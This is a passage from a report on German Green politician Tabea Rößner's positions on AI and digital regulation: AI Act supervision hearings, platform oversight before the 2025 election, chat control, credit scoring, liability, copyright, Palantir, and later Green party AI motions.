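Ehrig and AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, had both proposed an independent AI advisory board. Rößner, a Green member, asked Ehrig what it would do. When Ehrig began to describe the board under the DDG, Rößner interrupted to say she meant the one for AI. Ehrig thought its tasks would be similar, with members from science, business and civil society who could ask the authority about particular systems and publish their views. Rößner was not entirely convinced, and told Groß that checking products differs from regulating content. She asked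 him whether such a board would add anything. He pointed to the advisory bodies at EU level and left the decision to Germany. She concluded that the committee would have to discuss it.

She then asked Ehrig which authority should lead, and gave an argument for each of the main candidates: the Federal Network Agency already managed the forum where German market surveillance authorities meet, and the data protection authorities had special tasks under the AI Act anyway. Ehrig leaned towards the Federal Network Agency because it was already coordinating federal and state bodies under the DSA. Rößner ran out of time before she could ask about a centre of expertise.

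In the second round she asked Roth-Isigkeit whether a federal authority would require a change to the constitution, a treaty between the states, or just a law that needed the Bundesrat's consent. He saw no constitutional obstacle, because the federal government could rely on its power over economic law. He said a colleague, Mario Martini, preferred a treaty because a federal authority might otherwise supervise how state authorities themselves use AI.

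Her last question was how regulatory sandboxes could help start-ups while protecting fundamental rights. In these sandboxes, companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Roth-Isigkeit suggested that the states might run them as innovation centres. Glauner warned that a sandbox doesn't relax the Act's requirements, although the authority may choose not to impose fines.

Other experts brought up funding, which Rößner did not. Fetic said the new supervisors would need millions, and Glauner said the state often paid computer scientists too little to attract them. Funke-Kaiser tried to make Büttner-Thiel choose among four federal authorities, but she told him the decision was political. By then someone in the coalition should have had an answer. Rößner's questions were good, but she ended the hearing by thanking the experts for their valuable suggestions and promising to follow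 the process.

### Platforms and the 2025 election

On 29 January 2025, less than four weeks before the federal election, the committee examined how well the DSA was working. It had invited X, TikTok and Meta, but all three declined two days before the meeting, saying that they were very busy and the invitation had come too late. Rößner told the committee that the invitation had gone out with the usual notice. She had written to the companies again the day before, and only X had replied, refusing again. As chair she called this "to put it mildly, not acceptable". Jens Zimmermann of the SPD and Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU were just as angry, so she was speaking for more than her own party. But an ordinary committee can only invite companies, so the three faced no penalty for staying away.

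The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) records that Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the European Commission, said the Commission had designated 25 very large platforms and opened ten formal proceedings. She did not mention any fines. As a success, she cited the case of TikTok Lite, a scheme that rewarded people with vouchers for spending longer on the app. The Commission threatened to suspend it, and TikTok promised not to introduce it in Europe. After the first round of Romania's presidential election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data about its recommendation system, and it had recently ordered X to do the same.

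Ahead of the German election, the Commission and the Federal Network Agency had met the platforms and were about to hold a stress test. In Müller's example, somebody publishes a defamatory post about a leading candidate on the Saturday before the vote, and the test would show whether the police, regulators and platforms have the right phone numbers to get it removed within hours. They would also practise restoring a party's account that had been wrongly blocked.

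Rößner, now speaking as a Green, said that Meta and Google had cut back some of their commitments and asked what this meant for the platforms' risks. Nikolay said that Meta had so far changed none of its commitments under the EU's code against disinformation, despite Mark Zuckerberg's announcements, but that Google had withdrawn from the part about fact-checking. Rößner also asked whether the DSA made it easier to protect children on platforms based abroad, and whether researchers were getting the data it entitles them to. On children, Nikolay pointed to proceedings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook and to a planned app for checking users' ages. She admitted that researchers still had trouble getting even data that was already public. Outsiders can hardly check a platform's own account of its risks without such data.

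Rößner also asked about smaller platforms, for which the Federal Network Agency is responsible. Müller promised to work this into a later answer but never got the chance. In the plenary, a CDU/CSU motion on migration had just passed with the AfD's votes, and the SPD and the Greens called emergency meetings of their parliamentary groups, so Rößner broke off the session. Nikolay was just starting to reply to Mordhorst about American threats of tariffs over the DSA. Domscheit-Berg, who had not yet asked anything, was annoyed, and Rößner apologised and promised her written answers.

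### What Germany decided

The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and Germany missed the deadline. The collapse of the coalition and the early election explain part of the delay. But Rößner had asked for a quick decision twenty months before the deadline, and her own coalition governed for the first eleven of those months without making one. The Greens, by then in opposition, took up the matter in a motion in October 2025 (printed paper 21/2349), by which time Rößner had left parliament.

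The implementation act passed in June 2026 and makes the Federal Network Agency the central authority, as Ehrig and Kilian had suggested. This follows the model of the DDG and gives companies and users a clearer point of contact. But the act came ten months late, and in those months the AI Act's bans already applied in Germany without a law designating who should enforce them.

Critics object that the agency's new coordination centre cannot give other authorities instructions. If two authorities interpret the Act differently, the centre can try to help them agree but cannot overrule either. Roth-Isigkeit's warning about mixed administration is one reason to be cautious about giving the centre this power over state authorities. It does not explain why the centre should have no such power over other federal authorities, such as the financial regulator BaFin. The criticism is serious because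 Büttner-Thiel had feared disagreement between authorities and Rößner had asked for a good structure.

The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). One of the main reasons was that the technical standards were not ready, so Rößner's question about who would write them, and by when, turned out to be one of her best. The delay gives the Federal Network Agency more time to hire staff, but people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan will wait longer for the Act's protection.

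## How do digital rights shape her and the Greens' view of AI?

The Greens' AI motion of November 2018 already featured job applicants and borrowers prominently, two groups that now have to wait longer for the AI Act's protection. Rößner, who was working on legal affairs and consumer protection at the time, was the third signatory, after Anna Christmann and Dieter Janecek. The government of CDU/CSU and SPD was about to publish an AI strategy, and the Greens wanted to influence it.

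### The motion of 2018

Christmann, Janecek and colleagues, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, argued that a country can only set its own rules for AI if it can also research and build it. They feared Chinese-style surveillance and still more power for American technology companies. They wanted Europe to develop AI based on its own values, protect fundamental rights, and use the technology for the good of society and the environment. They thought this required a consistent legal framework and rejected the idea that such a framework would hold AI back.

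The Greens wanted the law to require that when software makes decisions about people, someone can trace those decisions and find out which data went into them. This applied above all to public benefits, education, health care and credit. Where less was at stake, a check in suspicious cases could be enough. Two and a half years later, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act also sorted uses by the harm they could do.

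Christmann and colleagues warned that biased training data could carry existing discrimination into software, for instance against women or people from immigrant families who apply for jobs. They also thought automated decisions could be less discriminatory than human ones. To find out which was happening, they wanted to strengthen works councils and the federal anti-discrimination office and let citizens contest decisions.

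Much of the motion was about money and research. The government had set aside 500,000 euros for a Franco-German research network, which the Greens called far too little. They asked for 100 million euros for independent AI institutes in 2019 alone. They also wanted an international AI summit modelled on the climate conferences, and a ban on lethal weapons that select and attack targets without real human control.

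The 2018 text deals mostly with harm to identifiable people, with autonomous weapons as the main exception. Such harm is comparatively easy to write into law. A rejected borrower, for example, can complain about a particular bank, and a court can decide whether the bank broke a rule. This approach works less well for a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon or that its operators can no longer control, because there may be no victim who can complain until it is too late. The focus was understandable in 2018, when language models could do very little, but Rößner was still choosing the same kind of examples in October 2023.

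### Chat control

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which critics call chat control. Hosting and messaging services would have to assess and reduce the risk that people use them to share images of abuse or groom children for abuse. If that was not enough, a court or an independent authority could issue a detection order requiring the service to search its users' content, including that of people not suspected of any wrongdoing.

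With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the provider cannot search it. Client-side scanning gets around this by using software on the user's phone to examine messages and pictures before the phone encrypts them and pass on anything suspicious.

Elina Eickstädt, spokeswoman for the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, explained the technology to Rößner's committee in a written statement, *Stellungnahme an den Ausschuss für Digitales zur CSA-Verordnung (“Chatkontrolle”)* (2023). To find known images, the software calculates a kind of fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes in a database. Small changes to a picture do not alter the hash, so the method is fairly reliable. But Eickstädt pointed out that whoever runs the database decides what the software looks for, and that attackers can alter harmless pictures to trigger a match.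 New images and grooming have no hash in any database, so a machine-learning model trained on examples has to detect them.

She assumed that such a model makes a mistake in 1 percent of cases, which she considered low. At that rate, it would wrongly report 10,000 out of one million harmless pictures. Real abuse images are rare, so false reports would far outnumber correct ones. If 100 of the million pictures were illegal and the model found all of them, about 99 percent of its roughly 10,100 reports would be wrong. Somebody would have to look at each of these private pictures to find out which reports were correct.

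Eickstädt put the error rate for text messages at 5 to 10 percent and EU traffic at ten billion messages a day, which gives up to a billion false reports daily. This is the worst case, in which every service scans every message. A provider could also set its software to report fewer messages, but it would then miss more illegal content. Even an error rate of 0.01 percent would produce a million false reports a day, so her conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

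Rößner chaired the public hearing on 1 March 2023. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023), she asked at the start whether anyone had checked the laptops in the room for stickers, since the committee had to be neutral. Her introduction gave the critics' arguments much more space than the supporters'. She called sexual violence against children a particularly serious crime and described what the Commission wanted, then said that many experts doubted whether searches without suspicion were proportionate, and that critics feared blanket surveillance of private communication, which would be hard to reconcile with fundamental rights.

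Rößner was speaking as chair and mostly reporting other people's doubts, so her remarks only suggest what she thought. No statement on chat control that she made as a Green member has been found so far. Her later demand that the EU continue to rule out mass surveillance also suggests that she shared these doubts, as does the 2021 coalition agreement, in which the three governing parties rejected the scanning of private communication.

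Markus Hartmann, who heads the central cybercrime unit of North Rhine-Westphalia's prosecutors, told the committee that most of these crimes take place on ordinary messengers, chat platforms and file hosts, and hardly any on the darknet, contrary to popular belief. A very large number of German investigations start with reports from outside Europe. He therefore supported a European centre and a duty for companies to report what they find.

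But he opposed compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. He said the state may put cameras in high-crime public places, but it does not hang them in every private home. His unit had been using AI on abuse images since 2017 and had developed its own tool. In his experience, AI is very good at checking an existing suspicion quickly but unsuitable for creating one, because even a low error rate would bring too many innocent people to the authorities' attention. He would accept comparing hashes on companies' servers, together with more resources for investigators.

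Hartmann's testimony is the more persuasive because his own unit would have received the extra leads. But his compromise would miss new pictures, which may show ongoing abuse, because hashes only find pictures that somebody has already classified. Server-side scanning also misses anything sent with end-to-end encryption. The critics did not refute this argument for scanning, but they showed that the Commission's method would be very intrusive and would overwhelm the people who check the reports.

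Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, an association of civil rights groups, told the Bundestag committee that the Commission's own review board had warned it about mass surveillance. In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that scanning orders should cover only people or groups under suspicion and should exempt encrypted chats. In October 2025 the German government, which no longer included the Greens, refused to support scanning without suspicion. The following month the member states agreed on a text that drops the obligation to scan and lets services continue to scan voluntarily. Parliament and the member states therefore both entered the trilogue without the general obligation that Rößner's committee had discussed.

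### Credit scores, discrimination and liability

The 2018 motion is also the fullest source for Rößner's views on consumers and algorithms. She returned to the subject in October 2023, using the example of credit scores that favour men. Two months later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely on it heavily. The AI Act adds duties for providers of scoring software and lets people ask for an explanation of decisions that affect them. As written, these rules are close to what she and her colleagues asked for in 2018.

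To get compensation, a victim normally has to prove that somebody made a mistake and that it caused the damage, which is difficult if nobody outside the company can see how the software works. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to make this easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the mistake caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

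Rößner did not bring up liability when she questioned the ministries about the trilogue deal in December 2023. Her own opinion of the directive has not yet been found.

Another directive, on product liability, did pass. It treats software as a product, so manufacturers have to pay for damage caused by defects even if they were not careless. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A woman who pays more for a loan because of a biased score cannot claim compensation under it. She has to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, and may still have to prove what happened inside the software. The failure of the AI liability proposal therefore left a gap for the kind of case that concerns Rößner.

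### News, deepfakes and copyright

One demand in the 2018 motion fits Rößner's 18 years in broadcasting especially well. Christmann and colleagues wanted a legal framework for AI that influences how people form opinions through news aggregators, articles written by software, and social media feeds sorted by algorithms. The framework might, for example, require platforms to label the use of AI.

EU law has since split this task between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act provides the openness about algorithms that Rößner welcomed in March 2024. The AI Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake picture, recording or video) to disclose that it was made with AI. The same applies to AI-written texts that inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has checked the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Newsrooms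 that meet both conditions can therefore publish such texts without a label.

No remarks by Rößner specifically about deepfakes have been found, so it is unclear whether she considered labels sufficient. Labels help honest publishers more than they hinder dishonest ones, because someone who fakes a video of a candidate will not label it. The quick removal that the Federal Network Agency was practising before the 2025 election is more useful in such cases.

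Her position on copyright is better documented. In October 2023 she argued that models would run out of fresh material if creative work no longer paid, an argument that also appeals to developers' own interests. EU law lets companies copy publicly available works for training unless the rights holder objects in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires model providers to respect such objections and to publish a summary of their training data. Neither rule guarantees payment to a journalist who has not objected, so the Act did not solve the problem Rößner had identified.

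### European firms and the Palantir dispute

Since 2018, the Greens have faced the objection that strict rules burden European companies. Their motion reasonably proposed reserving the strict duties for sensitive decisions and spending more on research. The research part was the weaker one. Germany and the EU passed the rules, but the European AI industry remained small. The Greens have since conceded part of this point, as their 2026 conference motion shows.

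Police use of software from the American company Palantir divided the Greens. The software connects separate police databases so that investigators can search them all at once and find links between people. In 2025 the Greens in Baden-Württemberg, who governed the state with the CDU, agreed to let the police there use it. Two years earlier the Federal Constitutional Court had found that the rules in Hesse and Hamburg did not limit such analysis enough.

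In November 2025, delegates at the federal party conference of Bündnis 90/Die Grünen in Hanover considered a motion on digital sovereignty. *Digitale Souveränität stärken* (2025) warned that Palantir's technology posed considerable constitutional risks and rested on business models at odds with data protection and fundamental rights. The version that the delegates adopted rejected Palantir's analysis software in principle but accepted AI analysis by the police, subject to clear legal limits, transparent checks, a defined purpose, and full control by the authorities over their own data.

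Both wings of the Greens could find support in the motion Rößner signed in 2018. It listed face recognition, the mass analysis of air passenger data and predictive policing as especially sensitive, and demanded that the state follow the rulings of the highest courts. It also allowed lawmakers to create narrow powers for individual purposes if necessary. The Greens in Stuttgart could therefore claim that a careful state law was enough. The federal party had the better case on dependence, because a Baden-Württemberg law restricting what officers do with the software cannot change who owns and develops it.

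### How the Greens argued after she left

Since 2025, the Greens have still used the language of rights, but they have put more weight on Europe's economy and independence. *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, October 2025) combined a call for faster implementation of the AI Act with innovation and digital sovereignty. A later motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Bundestagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen), was mainly about making Europe a place to build AI. The parliamentary group cited the US government's June 2026 intervention in the use of the newest models from the American company Anthropic.

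Sovereignty had already been one of the first points in the 2018 motion, but it had become more urgent now that a decision in Washington could affect the tools European companies use every day.

On platforms, the group stayed closer to Rößner's approach. *Bessere Plattformen für alle* (Bundestagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026), a decision of 21 April, based its argument on harm to young people. It argued that feeds that amplify emotional content can encourage problematic use, and that children who spend too much time online may miss experiences that are hard to make up for later. In June, a smaller party meeting in Sassnitz discussed AI use in the Greens' own offices. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2026) called AI the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution and admitted that people in the party were mostly using it without common standards.

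The party debated a motion called "Artificial intelligence with people at the centre" at its conference in Berlin on the first weekend of December 2026. Much of it would have been familiar to Rößner. The motion put human dignity and freedom first, promised to fight discrimination by AI, and held everyone who develops, sells or uses a system responsible for its risks.

In the submitted text of KI-03, the Greens described dangers well beyond anything in the 2018 motion. They warned of AI agents that hack companies and government portals, and of AI that spreads biological weapons. They also asked whether more autonomous AI could wipe out humanity, and answered that nobody knows. These warnings are the clearest departure from Rößner's line, because here the Greens treated the future abilities of AI systems as a political problem in their own right. *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, in which Berlin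 party member Felix Schachenmayr proposed stricter rules for data centres, reproduces the submitted text.

In the motion, the Greens also conceded to their critics that Europe, despite having good reasons to regulate digital technology, had invested "dramatically too little" in its own. They therefore called for at least 100 billion euros for AI and the necessary infrastructure in the next long-term EU budget, and for the state to buy from European providers. In 2018 they had asked for 100 million euros from the German budget for one year, so their ambition has clearly grown, even though the two sums cover different things.

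Franziska Brantner, who as state secretary in 2023 had defended self-regulation for foundation models, now co-led the party with Felix Banaszak. She told the delegates that the Greens wanted to lead the debate on regulating AI and on supporting European models, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen bei Wachstum und KI nicht auf der Bremse stehen* (2026). The Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) noted that younger speakers talked more about the risks, although young people use AI more than older people.

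The sharpest disagreement was over data centres. The submitted motion gave sustainable centres priority for connections to the power grid and rejected fossil power generation at new ones. Schachenmayr wanted to limit each new centre to 25 megawatts and stop expansion where the power came from gas or other fossil fuels. In *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*, Marxen (2026) wanted to delete the statement that Europe needs more data centres and to give people's water and energy supply priority over building them.

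In 2023, Rößner attacked the CDU/CSU for wanting to drop environmental requirements from the AI Act. Three years later, delegates who wanted stricter environmental requirements were in the minority at her own party's conference. *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* (Schulze, 2026) reported that they failed to get the requirements they wanted. The motion did include Rößner's old demand for transparency about energy use.
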